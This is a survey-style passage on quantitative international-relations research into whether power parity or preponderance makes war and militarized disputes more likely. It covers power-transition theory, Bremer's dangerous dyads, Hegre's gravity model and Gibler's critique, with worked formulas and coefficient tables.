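Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, thought that the test procedure in *The War Ledger* had very serious faults. They repeated the analysis with a more suitable procedure and with power data collected by Charles Doran and Wes Parsons. The relation between overtaking and war was significant at the 5 percent level for the three or four strongest states, and also for the full set of major powers, where the original study had found no such relation. The result therefore did not depend on one set of power estimates or one list of contenders, though it still rested largely on the same few wars.

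Kim looked for different cases in the period from 1648 to 1815. Organski had limited his theory to industrial times because he thought only industrialization could shift power quickly enough for one state to catch up with another. Kim relaxed that assumption because a state can also catch up by gaining allies, so he included each rival's supporters when comparing their strength.

Kim expects war to become more likely when a weaker state gains an ally that makes the two sides equal. The usual balance-of-power view is that such an ally restores the balance and helps to keep the peace.

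Kim had no industrial statistics for these years, so he built an index from army size, population and sea power. He counted only states with at least a tenth of the world's ocean-going naval strength. This left out Austria, Sweden, Prussia and the Ottoman Empire, for which he had no usable naval figures. Prussia and Austria fought two of the larger wars of the eighteenth century, so the omission is serious. He estimated how far other states would support a rival by comparing their alliance patterns instead of relying only on formal treaties between them.

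Great-power war was most likely when the challenger and its supporters had caught up with the dominant side. In Kim's model, the probability of war rises by about 0.34 as the weaker side goes from 15 percent of the stronger side's adjusted power to full equality. He gets this from the formula:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−3.139*r*))

where *r* is the weaker side's strength divided by the stronger side's. The result is 0.62 when *r* is 0.15 and 0.96 when *r* is 1.

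The lower figure should not be read as the real risk for a very unequal pair, because the formula leaves out every other variable and would give a probability of one half even if the weaker side had no power. The coefficient is more informative, and it implies that the odds of war increase about fourteenfold over this range. For example, if an unequal pair had a 5 percent risk, an equal pair would have a risk of about 43 percent.

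Kim also warns against taking his significance tests literally. Ten of the pairs come from the years 1800 to 1815 alone, and many of those were part of the same struggle against Napoleon. The list of wars also depends on definitions. The Seven Years' War, with 992,000 battle deaths, meets the standard of *The War Ledger*, while the War of the Austrian Succession, with 359,000, doesn't.

### Why neighbouring great powers fought near parity

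Another explanation fits the wars about as well. Moul reached the same conclusion about parity from a balance-of-power argument that doesn't assume a dominant state or a dissatisfied challenger. Much like Blainey, he argued that governments can't measure power exactly, so those of similar strength may disagree about who would win.

Moul tested the idea on the European great powers from 1815 to 1939, looking at those with no buffer between them. They fought six wars with one another in that time: the Crimean War, the War of Italian Unification, the Seven Weeks' War of 1866, the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars. He gives the following power scores for the years before Prussia's war with Austria in 1866:

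| Year | Prussia | Austria | Prussia as a percentage of Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 6.4 | 9.8 | 65 |
| 1861 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 95 |
| 1862 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 86 |
| 1863 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 85 |
| 1864 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 87 |
| 1865 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 95 |

The war came near parity, but Prussia had already reached 95 percent of Austria's score in 1861, mostly because Austria's had fallen. The ratio then stayed above 80 percent for five years before the two fought each other, and in 1864 they fought together against Denmark. A government that used this series to predict the war would have identified the right pair but could have been five years off on the date.

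Alliances and distance make power harder to compare. For the Crimean War, Moul had to estimate how much of their strength Britain and France retained after shipping it from Portsmouth and Marseilles. He calls his estimate of the power ratio, 1.22, "arbitrary, but reasonable". That is probably true, but when reasonable estimates cover a wide range, a researcher who expects parity can easily arrive at one that shows it.

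Moul returned to the question in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989* (2003), which covered a longer period. He thought researchers had by then reduced two complicated theories to the question of whether two states with similar power scores fight more. He objected to studies that mixed ordinary balances of power with nuclear "balances of terror", looked only at individual pairs of states, or ignored geography, alliances and the inability of some governments to use their countries' resources. Once he removed these distortions, he found very strong evidence that approximate parity encouraged war between great powers that were in dispute.

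Moul studied great powers that were already in dispute, so his finding is about whether disputes escalate, not how often they begin. His corrections are sensible, but each requires a judgement about particular cases, and with so few great-power wars, a small number of judgements can greatly affect the result.

### Regional hierarchies

The obvious way to get more cases is to look beyond the great powers. Douglas Lemke, who studied this problem throughout the 1990s, proposed that the world contains many hierarchies, and that a region can have its own dominant state, rules about territory and influence, and dissatisfied challenger. Bolivia could not have replaced Britain as the leading world power in the nineteenth century, but it could still care very much about its place in South America.

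Lemke (2002) tested the theory in Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America, and found that both parity and dissatisfaction were associated with war around the world. This pattern is hard to attribute to the peculiarities of Germany in 1914 or 1939, which could easily dominate a study of the great powers.

The effects differed by region, though. Lemke concluded that differences in economic and political development were the likely cause. That would fit Organski's emphasis on development, but four regions are a small sample for choosing between explanations, since they also differ in terrain, colonial history and outside interference.

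### How to tell whether a state is dissatisfied

Half of the overtakings in *The War Ledger* led to no major war, so power-transition theory needs the challenger's dissatisfaction to explain why the others did. Dissatisfaction can't explain this if researchers can identify it only after they know whether a war took place. They could then call every peaceful challenger satisfied and every warlike one dissatisfied, and no case would count against the theory.

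Organski proposed signs of dissatisfaction that an observer could check before a war. E-IR, an online publisher on international relations, lists two of them: the rising state has no alliance with the dominant power, and it had no part in creating the existing order. At least the second sign can't be a result of the war, because the order is usually decades old. But that sign changes too slowly to explain why a state accepts its position for forty years and then stops.

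Later researchers have mostly compared the dominant state's allies with the challenger's, assuming that states with similar interests choose similar partners. They usually measure the similarity with a correlation called Kendall's tau-b, which Kim also used to estimate how much support each side would get.

Suppose there are eight other states. Two are allied with both rivals, one is allied only with the dominant state, one is allied only with the challenger, and four are allied with neither. The index is (2 × 4 − 1 × 1) / 15, or 0.47, where 15 is the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. If the challenger replaced the two shared allies with two of the four unallied states, the index would fall to −0.6, and a researcher would record the challenger as much more dissatisfied.

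This measure is not independent of conflict, since governments choose allies partly because they expect to fight. If two states foresee a war and join opposing alliances to prepare for it, their dissatisfaction score rises before the war, even if the score reflects only their expectation of war. Wayman acknowledges in his own study that war, hostility and even anticipated war all affect alliance patterns, and he warns against drawing causal conclusions from the correlations. A rapid military build-up, which researchers have also treated as a sign of dissatisfaction, has the same problem.

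In their study of the 1894–1895 war between Japan and China, Greve and Levy argue that researchers have not measured satisfaction adequately and should pay more attention to status. Japan wanted the West to recognize it as a great power and resented its place in an East Asian order that China dominated. It also saw China's control over Korea as an economic and military threat. Several crises passed without war, and Japan chose to fight only after it had reached parity with China.

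The sequence fits the theory well, but Greve and Levy also find that Japanese beliefs changed partly because Japan's power had grown. In that case the shift toward parity helps cause the dissatisfaction. A state may tolerate an arrangement while it is weak and find it intolerable once it is strong enough to change it. Similarly, in Powell's bargaining model a state becomes dissatisfied when it could gain more by fighting than it already has.

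A statistical model that includes both power and dissatisfaction may then attribute to dissatisfaction a change that growing power produced. Steinback and Childs (2023) say in *The Deficiency of Disparity* that researchers in this tradition have still not agreed on how to measure satisfaction.

### Who attacks, when, and why

DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, assessed the whole line of research by the standards of the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Lakatos accepted that scientists protect a theory's central assumptions when the evidence goes against them. He judged the changes they made to the theory by whether they led to new predictions that turned out to be right, or only explained the failures away.

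By that standard, DiCicco and Levy thought the research had generally made progress. Their example was Lemke's multiple hierarchies, which showed researchers where to look for evidence they had not used before. But DiCicco and Levy found signs of decline in the theory's treatment of three connected matters: when the war should begin, who should start it and what causes it.

A rising challenger has no obvious reason to start a war, since it can expect better terms if it waits. In Fearon's model of the commitment problem, the *declining* state attacks.

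In the modern theory, as Steinback and Childs describe it, either the challenger attacks as it approaches parity or the dominant state strikes to protect its position. This may well be true to history, but a theory that allows an attack by either side, at any point in a period of fifteen years or more, is much easier to confirm than one that specifies a date and an attacker. The association between overtaking and great-power war could be real even if Organski's explanation of it is wrong.

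Defenders of the theory were already working on these gaps before the criticism appeared. *Parity and War*, a 1996 collection edited by Kugler and Lemke, used game theory and other mathematical methods to turn Organski's intuitive claims into explicit models. It also extended the theory to arms build-ups, territorial threats, nuclear deterrence and civil conflict. Its best defence of the theory was the range of cases it covered, from nineteenth-century South America to the collapse of the Soviet Union. That range is good evidence that the theory is useful, but it doesn't settle which side has the motive to attack.

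### The United States and China

Many readers are now interested in the theory mainly for whether China's rise will lead to a war with the United States. The answer depends first on how one measures power. By CINC score, China overtook the United States in the 1990s. At market exchange rates, its gross domestic product (GDP) has stayed below 80 percent of the American figure. As Steinback and Childs point out, one measure may therefore indicate a transition while the other puts the challenger outside the range where the theory expects a war.

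If the index is the right measure of power, the decades of peace since China overtook the United States count against the theory, unless China was satisfied during those years. If GDP is the right measure, the theory cannot yet be tested on this case. Neither measure explains why US-China relations were fairly stable in the 1990s and 2000s and then got much worse.

Total power may also be the wrong measure for a war over Taiwan. Steinback and Childs argue that China could have an advantage there even if it stayed weaker overall, because its missiles could keep American aircraft carriers far from its coast. They suggest that China might challenge the United States in its own region before trying to lead the world. Japan did something similar in 1904, when it attacked Russia, which had more than twice its CINC score. Japan could use more of its strength in Manchuria than Russia could, and it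 won.

Governments also have little control over the variables in the theory. To avoid a transition, a dominant state would have to outgrow its challenger or persuade it to accept the existing order. Steinback and Childs think that population, energy use and national product change too slowly to be useful in a crisis, and they doubt that outsiders could make China satisfied with that order. They would use the theory to identify possible challengers, and study the armed forces and geography involved to work out what would happen in a war.

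## Studies of all pairs of states

Great powers have fought each other too rarely to show whether parity or preponderance makes war more likely. From the 1970s, some researchers turned to ordinary pairs of states, most of which never competed for world leadership, and compared the pairs that fought with the many that didn't. This gave them far more cases and broadened the question from who fights over world leadership to whether unequal power affects the chance of war between any two countries.

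### Neighbours and the ten-to-one rule

Two of the early tests appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Garnham (1976), in *Power Parity and Lethal International Violence, 1969–1973*, expected neighbouring states to be more likely to kill each other's people if they were equally powerful. He tested this with pattern recognition, a technique for finding characteristics that separate violent pairs from peaceful ones. His result went against the usual balance-of-power claim.

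Garnham limited the study to neighbours, so peace between distant states such as Bolivia and Nepal did not count as evidence. But the relative power of two states changes little in five years, so his test compares different pairs and can't show what happens when a pair becomes more or less equal.

In *Overwhelming Preponderance as a Pacifying Condition Among Contiguous Asian Dyads, 1950–1969*, Weede (1976) claimed that only an overwhelming advantage, of ten to one or more, substantially reduced the risk of war. A state three times as strong as its neighbour would still have to worry about a fight, and the neighbour might still think one worthwhile. If Weede is right, a study that fits a straight line from equality to extreme inequality could easily miss the effect, because most of the drop in risk would come at around ten to one.

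Weede chose Asia because he thought its neighbouring states had more irreconcilable conflicts of interest in those decades than neighbours elsewhere, and no multilateral arrangements to neutralize them. Preponderance can only prevent a war that some state might otherwise want to fight, so Asia was a sensible place to test its effect. But his finding covers only one region and twenty years, which he selected because he expected the effect there. The data mostly supported him, but the result was statistically significant only when he combined preponderance with other explanatory variables.

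In unpublished work from the same period, the answer varied with the test used. The political scientist R. J. Rummel and his assistants ran a series of tests on conflict between states in 1955, which he later summarized in *Unpublished Research And Results On International Relations And Conflict*. One test used 182 directed pairs and found that *disparity* in power was among the best predictors of conflict. Another took 14 states one at a time, looked at each one's behaviour towards 13 others, and found that *parity* was the best predictor.

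The samples may explain the difference. In a study of one state at a time, that state's size is constant and only the size of its possible opponents varies. In a pooled sample of many states, the larger ones have both bigger advantages over their opponents and more conflicts, so a measure of disparity may partly reflect the size of the state. Rummel's dimensions of conflict also covered hostile communications, not just military violence, and powerful countries have many occasions to send hostile messages.

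### Bremer's dangerous dyads

*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer 1992) set the pattern for later work. It studied the onset of interstate war among all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and compared seven characteristics that theory or earlier evidence had linked to war: whether the two states were close together, about equal in power, major powers, allied, undemocratic, economically advanced and highly militarized.

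Bremer first examined each characteristic separately, then put them together in a statistical model. The second step is important because the characteristics overlap. Neighbours, for example, often ally with each other and also fight more than distant states. When Bremer looked at alliances alone, allies fought more wars than other pairs. He suggested that this was only because allies tend to be neighbours, and in his final model allies fought less than other pairs.

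Bremer also revised the model once, because he was surprised that militarization seemed to have no effect. He replaced militarization with a variable that combined it with alliance. Ray (2005), in *Constructing Multivariate Analyses (of Dangerous Dyads)*, compares the rankings from all three steps. In the table below, a plus sign means the characteristic goes with more war, and a minus sign means less.

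| Characteristic of the pair | Rank when examined alone | Rank in the first model | Rank in the revised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 1 (+) | 1 (+) | 1 (+) |
| Major-power status | 2 (+) | 4 (+) | 6 (+) |
| Alliance | 3 (+) | 6 (not significant) | 2 (−) |
| Militarization | 4 (+) | 7 (not significant) | 7 (+), combined with alliance |
| Democracy | 5 (−) | 2 (−) | 4 (−) |
| Economic development | 6 (+) | 3 (−) | 3 (−) |
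| Large power difference | 7 (−) | 5 (−) | 5 (−) |

When Bremer examined seven characteristics of pairs of states separately, a large power difference had the weakest relationship with war. It rose to fifth in his revised model. His summary therefore ranks the absence of overwhelming preponderance fifth among six conditions that make a pair prone to war, behind contiguity and the absence of an alliance, of an advanced economy and of democracy, and ahead of the presence of a major power.

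The sign of the estimate for a large power difference may be better evidence than its low rank, though the rank has attracted more attention. The estimates for alliance and development changed sign when Bremer added the other variables. The estimate for a large power difference was negative every time, so the other variables don't seem to account for it.

Bremer was inconsistent even about this. Ray points out that the tables in Bremer's paper link the *absence* of a large power difference to war, while in one passage Bremer writes that overwhelming preponderance makes war more likely. Ray decided that Bremer meant that inequality reduces the risk. He is almost certainly right, because Bremer's conclusion agrees with the tables and the passage looks like a slip.

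The ranks in the two models depend on the proportional change in the probability of war associated with each characteristic and on how Bremer defined his categories. They don't show how many wars each characteristic accounts for. A yes-or-no variable for a large power difference has the same value for all pairs on the same side of its threshold. With a threshold of ten to one, for instance, perfect equality and a ratio of nine to one both count as the absence of preponderance, while eleven to one and a thousand to one both count as its presence.

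The ranking also changes easily. In a 1993 article, Bremer added one variable to his first model: whether the world had a leading or hegemonic state at the time. Democracy then became the most important influence on war, ahead of proximity, and the presence of a major power no longer had a significant effect. The difference between fourth place and sixth therefore deserves little weight. Ray objects more broadly that a model with so many variables can't show which of them caused another's estimate to change. Preponderance moved from seventh place to fifth, and the published rankings don't show why.

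The observations also aren't independent. If two countries are at peace this year, they will probably be at peace next year for the same reasons, so a hundred peaceful years between Sweden and Portugal are not a hundred separate pieces of evidence. Early studies often treated them as if they were, which made the results look more certain than they were. By 2005, researchers could no longer publish a study of this kind without dealing with the problem. *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* (Buhaug 2005) retested the results of Bremer's article with new and updated data.

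### How much inequality lowers the risk of a dispute

Bremer's design became a template for later studies. The documentation for peacesciencer, a software package for conflict research, includes a short program that runs a version of his analysis on the years from 1816 to 2010. The program differs from the original in two ways that are typical of later work. It predicts the onset of militarized disputes instead of wars, and it replaces the threshold for preponderance with a continuous measure, the weaker side's CINC score divided by the stronger side's. This ratio is highest at parity, so a positive estimate would support the preponderance school. Most other studies invert the ratio, so a negative estimate would mean the same thing.

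By the end of the 1990s, researchers mostly used models of this kind to test whether democracies fight each other, and included a capability ratio only to control for relative power. The best-known examples come from Bruce Russett and John Oneal, whose 2001 book found that democracy, trade and membership of international organizations all reduced the risk of a dispute, as did a large power advantage for one side.

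Ray collected the results of a dozen such studies from 1993 to 2002. Of the eleven estimates he lists for the capability ratio, eight are negative, two are not statistically significant and one is positive. These results support the preponderance school, but less strongly than eleven separate tests would, because several of the studies share authors and most analyze much the same data. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) still finds no consensus on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to lead to militarized disputes, and argues that researchers have generally overlooked how a state's power declines with distance.

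The size of the effect is easiest to see in a particular model. For pairs of developing states from 1951 to 2000, the estimated coefficient on the natural logarithm of the capability ratio is about −0.16. The odds of a dispute therefore change by a factor of *r*^(−0.16), where *r* is the ratio:

| Capability ratio | Odds of a dispute compared with an equal pair |
|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1.00 |
| 2:1 | 0.90 |
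| 10:1 | 0.69 |
| 100:1 | 0.48 |

A tenfold advantage is associated with about 31 percent lower odds, a moderate effect, somewhat smaller than the 39 percent reduction associated with an alliance in the same model. When one neighbour is ten times as strong as the other, the pair still has more than two-thirds of the risk of an equal pair. The table also assumes that every doubling has the same effect, with no sudden drop at ten to one, so it can't test Weede's version of the claim.

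### Disputes, escalation and war

Most of these results are about the onset of disputes and may not apply to wars. Bremer's 1993 article examined both outcomes and found that several characteristics affected them differently. Alliances reduced the risk of a dispute but had no significant effect on the risk of war. Disputes were less likely when both states were highly militarized, but the estimated effect on war was positive and not significant.

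For pairs of developing states, a tenfold advantage is associated with 23 percent lower odds of a dispute starting and 29 percent lower odds of a dispute in which either state uses force. The two effects are similar, so the pacifying effect of inequality doesn't seem to disappear when disputes involve force, though neither outcome is war.

Studies of escalation look at what happens after a dispute has begun. Daniel Geller's 1993 study of long-standing rivals found that their disputes were more likely to end in war when the two sides were equal or becoming more equal than when one had a stable advantage. Moul found much the same for great powers already in dispute. Rivals are a good group to study because they plainly have something to fight about. They are also unusual, since a state that is far weaker than its enemy will rarely keep up a rivalry for decades unless it has some source of strength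 that the index doesn't count.

A researcher who studies only existing disputes has no information about the states that backed down beforehand. In 2000, William Reed proposed a model that addresses this by estimating the onset and escalation of disputes together. One equation predicts whether two states have a dispute, and another predicts whether the dispute becomes a war. The model also estimates the correlation between the unmeasured causes of onset and escalation. For example, a weak state that is unusually determined is more likely to get into a dispute and more likely to let it become a war. The model can allow for this through the correlation, even though determination isn't in the data. The correction is reliable only if the model's assumptions are sound, because nobody observes how the disputes that never began would have ended.

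The way researchers record escalation can also distort the results. *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets*, an online guide to conflict data, gives the example of the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil. COW's dispute data treat it as part of a confrontation that began in 1993. That confrontation became a war only because a long series of small clashes, ending with the skirmishes of 1999, brought the total to around 1,000 deaths. A file with one entry for each onset records the war under 1993, so a test of escalation would relate the balance of power in that year to a decision to fight six years later.

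### What happens near parity

None of these models shows why equal pairs fight more. In a 2003 study, Reed tried to test one explanation, that equal states are more likely to disagree about who would win.

He used a heteroskedastic probit, a model that estimates two things at once. An ordinary probit gives every pair of states an average tendency to have a dispute, *m*, and assumes that unmeasured influences push pairs above or below this average by similar amounts. In a heteroskedastic probit, the typical size of those influences, σ, can vary from pair to pair. The probability of a dispute is:

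Pr(dispute) = Φ(*m*/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Reed let σ depend on the balance of power. If equality makes it harder for states to judge their chances, their behaviour should be less predictable near parity, and σ should be larger. His results supported this.

Because disputes are rare, a small increase in σ can greatly raise their probability. Suppose that an equal and an unequal pair have the same average tendency to fight, with *m* at −3 for both. If σ is 1 for the unequal pair and 1.2 for the equal pair, the probability of a dispute is about 0.14 percent for the unequal pair and 0.62 percent for the equal pair, more than four times as high.

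But σ measures what the researcher can't predict, which may differ from what the two governments can't predict. Some equal pairs have a bitter dispute over territory and others have no dispute at all. If the data don't record these disputes, equal pairs will look unpredictable even if every government knows exactly how a war would end. Unequal pairs may look more predictable because most of them have no reason to fight. The estimate is therefore consistent with the argument about uncertainty, but also with several other explanations.

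Crisher (2014), in *Inequality Amid Equality*, also argues from uncertainty, but about the costs of war rather than its outcome. A pair of small states with equal armies and a pair of nuclear powers are both "balanced", but a mistake would do far more damage to the nuclear powers. Crisher expects uncertainty about these costs to grow with the capabilities of the states involved, making it more likely that one side will demand too much.

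The bargaining example in which A doesn't know B's cost of fighting shows how this could work. In that example, B's cost could be anything from 0 to 0.4, and the probability of war was 37.5 percent. If the range were 0 to 0.8, B's average cost would double, but A would demand more and the probability of war would rise to about 44 percent.

Crisher expects escalation to go the other way. A first clash shows how much harm each side is willing to inflict and endure, which can help them settle, but it is informative only if they can hurt each other badly. So more capable pairs should have more conflicts, but fewer of these should escalate. His tests on balanced pairs from 1946 to 2001 support both predictions.

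Capability therefore has opposite effects on onset and escalation in these results, so it could raise or lower the number of wars overall. Nuclear weapons may partly explain the lower rate of escalation, because both sides had them in several of the most capable pairs after 1945, which gave their leaders a strong reason to stop after the first clash.

### Unequal ratios and growing power

Crisher's result shows that a capability ratio leaves out the two states' absolute strength. A ratio of one to one could describe the United States and the Soviet Union or two small islands. Hegre thinks this omission distorts much of the research, because most studies of conflict between states don't properly account for size.

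Hegre's solution is a gravity model, which he takes from the linguist George Zipf. In physics, the attraction between two bodies increases with their masses and decreases with the distance between them. *Trade Dependence or Size Dependence?* (Hegre 2009) describes the equivalent for trade, where the volume between two countries is proportional to the product of their sizes. Hegre's 2008 article applies the idea to conflict. Large countries have more reasons and more means to fight, so they should have more disputes, especially with countries nearby. He argues that size and distance are more strongly related to conflict than any other factor that studies of pairs have identified.

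After controlling for size, Hegre finds that unequal pairs appear to be less prone to conflict, as the preponderance school maintains. Hegre also finds that the risk of conflict rises if one country becomes more powerful while the other stays the same, which seems to contradict the first finding.

Some algebra shows how both can be true. Let *S* be the power of the stronger state and *W* that of the weaker one, and suppose that the logarithm of the odds of conflict is:

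log-odds = constant + *a* ln *S* − *c* ln(*S*/*W*)

Here *a* measures how much risk increases with the stronger state's power, and *c* how much it decreases with inequality. If the stronger state doubles its power, both terms change. The first adds *a* ln 2 and the second subtracts *c* ln 2, so the total change is:

(*a* − *c*) ln 2

The risk rises whenever *a* is greater than *c*, even though the pair has become more unequal. If the weaker state instead loses half its power, the ratio changes by the same amount but *S* stays the same, so the log-odds fall by *c* ln 2.

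Here are some results for invented values of 0.5 for *a* and 0.3 for *c*, starting from two states with 10 units of power each:

| Change | Resulting power | Ratio | Odds of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 10 | 1:1 | 1.00 |
| One state doubles its power | 20 and 10 | 2:1 | 1.15 |
| One state loses half its power | 10 and 5 | 2:1 | 0.81 |
| One state takes half of the other's power | 15 and 5 | 3:1 | 0.88 |
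| Both states double their power | 20 and 20 | 1:1 | 1.41 |

The second and third rows have the same ratio, but one pair is more likely to fight than the original pair and the other is less likely. In this model, whether a ratio of two to one is safer than equality depends on how the two states became unequal.

With these values, a hundredfold gain by one side would multiply the odds of conflict by 100^0.2, or about 2.5. Using only the coefficient on the ratio would give a fall of three-quarters, but that calculation wrongly holds *S* constant, when a hundredfold gain in one state's strength also raises *S*.

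The equation can also be written as:

log-odds = constant + (*a* − *c*) ln *S* + *c* ln *W*

This form contains no ratio. The risk increases with the power of each state, and the "pacifying" effect of inequality is the effect of a smaller *W*. A pure gravity model, in which the power of both states matters equally, has *a* equal to twice *c*. It would therefore produce a negative coefficient on the ratio even if no strong state had ever deterred a weak one. To show that inequality reduces conflict beyond the effect of size, *c* would have to be more than half of *a*, and in the invented example it is only slightly more.

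This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed. If a researcher leaves *S* out of the model, the estimated coefficient on the ratio includes part of *S*'s effect, because very unequal pairs tend to include a very powerful state. The coefficient is then roughly −*c* + *ak*, where *k* measures how closely the stronger state's power rises with the ratio in that sample. With the values above, the coefficient would be −0.1 in a sample where *k* is 0.4 and +0.1 in one where *k* is 0.8, so two researchers could study the same world and find opposite signs.

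Bremer's results already contained a rough version of this. In his models, war was less likely if one state had an overwhelming advantage and more likely if the pair included a major power. If a state grew into a major power and gained an overwhelming advantage over its neighbour, both effects would apply. In his first model, major-power status had the larger effect, so the risk of war would rise. In the revised model, the overwhelming advantage had the larger effect, so the risk would fall slightly. His data are not a good guide to whether one country's growth makes its neighbours safer.

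Hegre's claim about growth still rests on comparing many pairs of states, most of which differ from one another far more than any one pair changes over time. The model implies that a country whose power doubles will have the same risk as a country that was always twice as powerful. This could overstate the risk if large countries fight more for reasons that growth doesn't bring, such as long borders. It could also understate the risk, because a country that is becoming strong may alarm others more than one that has always been strong.

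Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, studies pairs of states in which one expects the balance of power to shift against it. He finds that the greater that state's advantage before the shift, the more likely it is to attack first. His cases include states whose rivals have nuclear programmes, which could soon make a country that is weak by every ordinary measure very hard to defeat.

The starting balance makes little difference in Fearon's simple model of preventive war. If the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by 20 percentage points, the declining state's incentive to attack is only slightly greater when that chance starts at 5 percent than when it starts at 30. Schub's result comes from adding that a war against a much weaker opponent costs less, and that its nearly certain outcome appeals to leaders who dislike gambling. Both additions give a strong state that expects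 to lose its advantage more reason to attack while it is still far ahead.

Schub's cases are not a random selection either. A weak state facing a very powerful enemy has an especially strong reason to want nuclear weapons, so the same hostility could produce both the programme and the attack. But his finding limits what anyone can conclude from the average pair of states. A large advantage goes with fewer disputes across all pairs, most of which expect no sudden change, but with more attacks where the stronger side expects to lose that advantage soon.

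## Whether inequality causes the peace

Unequal pairs of states have fewer disputes than equal pairs, but the inequality may not be the reason. Gibler (2017) argues in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* that the pattern comes from how, when and where states enter the international system. If he is right, a government that makes itself much stronger than its neighbour shouldn't expect the lower risk of disputes that unequal pairs have on average.

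### Neighbours that enter the system together

New states tend to arrive in regional groups. The COW capability data add six states in 1918, mostly in eastern Europe, 18 in 1960, nearly all in Africa, and 13 in 1991, mostly former Soviet republics. States in the same group often have similar economies and equally young governments, so they start out fairly equal. They also share new borders to fight about. Because capabilities change slowly, these neighbours stay fairly equal for decades while they quarrel. A very unequal pair is more likely to be an old power and a small, distant state that share no border.

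The appendix to the article, *Lack of change in CINC scores across time*, has good evidence for the geographical part of this argument. Of the 399 pairs that share a land border, 105 entered the system in the same year, compared with about 14 if entry dates were unrelated to geography. The stronger side's share of the pair's combined capabilities averages 0.75 (a ratio of about three to one) in neighbouring pairs that entered together, and 0.86 (about six to one) in pairs that neither share a border nor entered together. Neighbours that entered together are therefore only relatively equal.

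Pairs of states that entered the international system in the same year are also more prone to disputes. In one of Gibler's models, their odds of a dispute are about 80 percent higher than those of pairs that entered in different years, with contiguity, region and relative power held constant.

### How slowly capabilities change

Gibler finds only 83 state-years between 1816 and 2001 in which a state's CINC score changed by more than 0.02, about 0.6 percent of the 14,129 state-years in the data. Nearly all of the changes connected with a war came during or after it, which suggests that wars changed the balance of power more often than changes in the balance caused wars.

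A theory that uses relative power to explain when states fight has a problem if the balance of power doesn't change. If the balance between two neighbours is the same for forty years and they fight in only one of those years, it can't explain why they fought in that year. It could still explain why they fought and another pair didn't.

The threshold of 0.02 is a poor test of stability for most states, though. A state with a score of 0.002 would have to grow elevenfold in a single year to reach it. If two states each have a score of 0.002 and one doubles its score, the change is only a tenth of the threshold, but that state's share of the pair's power rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

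COW's compilers also had to estimate many of the underlying figures. Only 21 percent of the urban population values and 44 percent of the iron and steel values come from an identifiable source. Interpolation draws a smooth line between known values, so it hides sudden jumps.

Gibler's evidence, which comes from pairs of states, is better. A pair's balance of power when it first appears in the data predicts most of its later balance. But the average pair appears for only about 31 years, so this shows more about stability over a generation than over a century.

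### What happens to the estimate when Gibler adds controls

Gibler's basic model predicts the onset of a militarized dispute from the stronger side's share, whether the two states are allied, democratic or contiguous, and how long they have been at peace. He then adds other variables to see whether the estimate for relative power holds. In the appendix, he repeats the main models with the share adjusted for the loss of strength over distance, and reports that the results agree with those in the article.

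In the table below, a negative coefficient means that more unequal pairs have fewer disputes. Multiplying a coefficient by the change in the share, then raising *e* to that power, gives the factor by which the odds change. Moving from equality to a ten-to-one ratio raises the share by 0.41, so a coefficient of −0.304 multiplies the odds by e^(−0.304 × 0.41), or 0.88.

| Added to the basic model | Coefficient on the stronger side's share | Standard error | Odds of a dispute at ten to one, compared with equality |
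|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.304 | 0.150 | 0.88 |
| Three rival pairs | −0.049 | 0.156 | 0.98 |
| Small island states | −0.078 | 0.151 | 0.97 |
| Region and same year of entry | −0.269 | 0.153 | 0.90 |
| Balance when the pair began | −0.668 | 0.229 | 0.76 |
| Balance when the pair began, and rivalry | −0.358 | 0.237 | 0.86 |

The effect is small even in the basic model, where a tenfold advantage goes with 12 percent lower odds of a dispute. It almost disappears when Gibler adds a variable for three pairs: the United States and the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union and China, and the two Koreas. A general law about relative power should not depend on three pairs out of more than 21,000.

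But all three pairs were fairly close to parity and had a great many disputes, so controlling for them was bound to weaken the link between parity and disputes. Some very unequal pairs also had many disputes. Gibler lists nine between the United States and Haiti, and eight between the United States and Ecuador, at times when the American share was about 0.99. Controlling for those pairs would strengthen the link. The three Cold War rivalries are also among the cases that parity theorists most want to explain.

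Small island states also affect the estimate. A pair that includes one has about 97 percent lower odds of a dispute than other pairs, and Gibler says these pairs grossly inflate the number of peaceful pairs at preponderance. Whether to control for these pairs depends on why they are peaceful. If nobody has a quarrel with a remote island, its peace isn't evidence about the effect of power. If it avoids disputes because it has no means of fighting, its weakness causes the peace, and the control removes part of the effect the model should measure. Hegre's work on size gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously. Both explanations are probably true, but the model can't separate them.

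Region and year of entry come closest to measuring Gibler's own explanation, and adding them changes the coefficient only slightly, from −0.304 to −0.269. It loses statistical significance only because the original estimate was barely significant. Gibler gets a similar result when he measures power as the weaker side's capabilities divided by the stronger side's, with the coefficient falling from 0.148 in the basic model to 0.113 with region and year of entry. He concludes that the effect of parity is spurious, meaning that other factors produce it. His results are better evidence that the effect is fragile than that how states formed explains it.

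The lack of statistical significance also doesn't show that the effect is zero. With the three rival pairs controlled, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 14 percent lower odds of a dispute at a power ratio of ten to one to 11 percent higher odds. This casts doubt on a large general effect, such as the 31 percent reduction that a similar model gives for pairs of developing states, but doesn't rule out a small one.

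### Whether rivalry comes first

The last two rows of the table compare pairs of states that began with the same balance of power. The pairs that are now closer to parity have more disputes, as power-transition writers would expect. Gibler argues that the hostility comes first and causes the move toward parity, because the weaker of two rivals arms to keep up.

He tests this by measuring how far each pair has moved from its original balance. A move of 0.1 toward parity goes with 13 percent higher odds of a dispute. Once he controls for rivalry, the figure falls to 4 percent and is no longer statistically significant. Rivalry multiplies the odds of a dispute by about seven.

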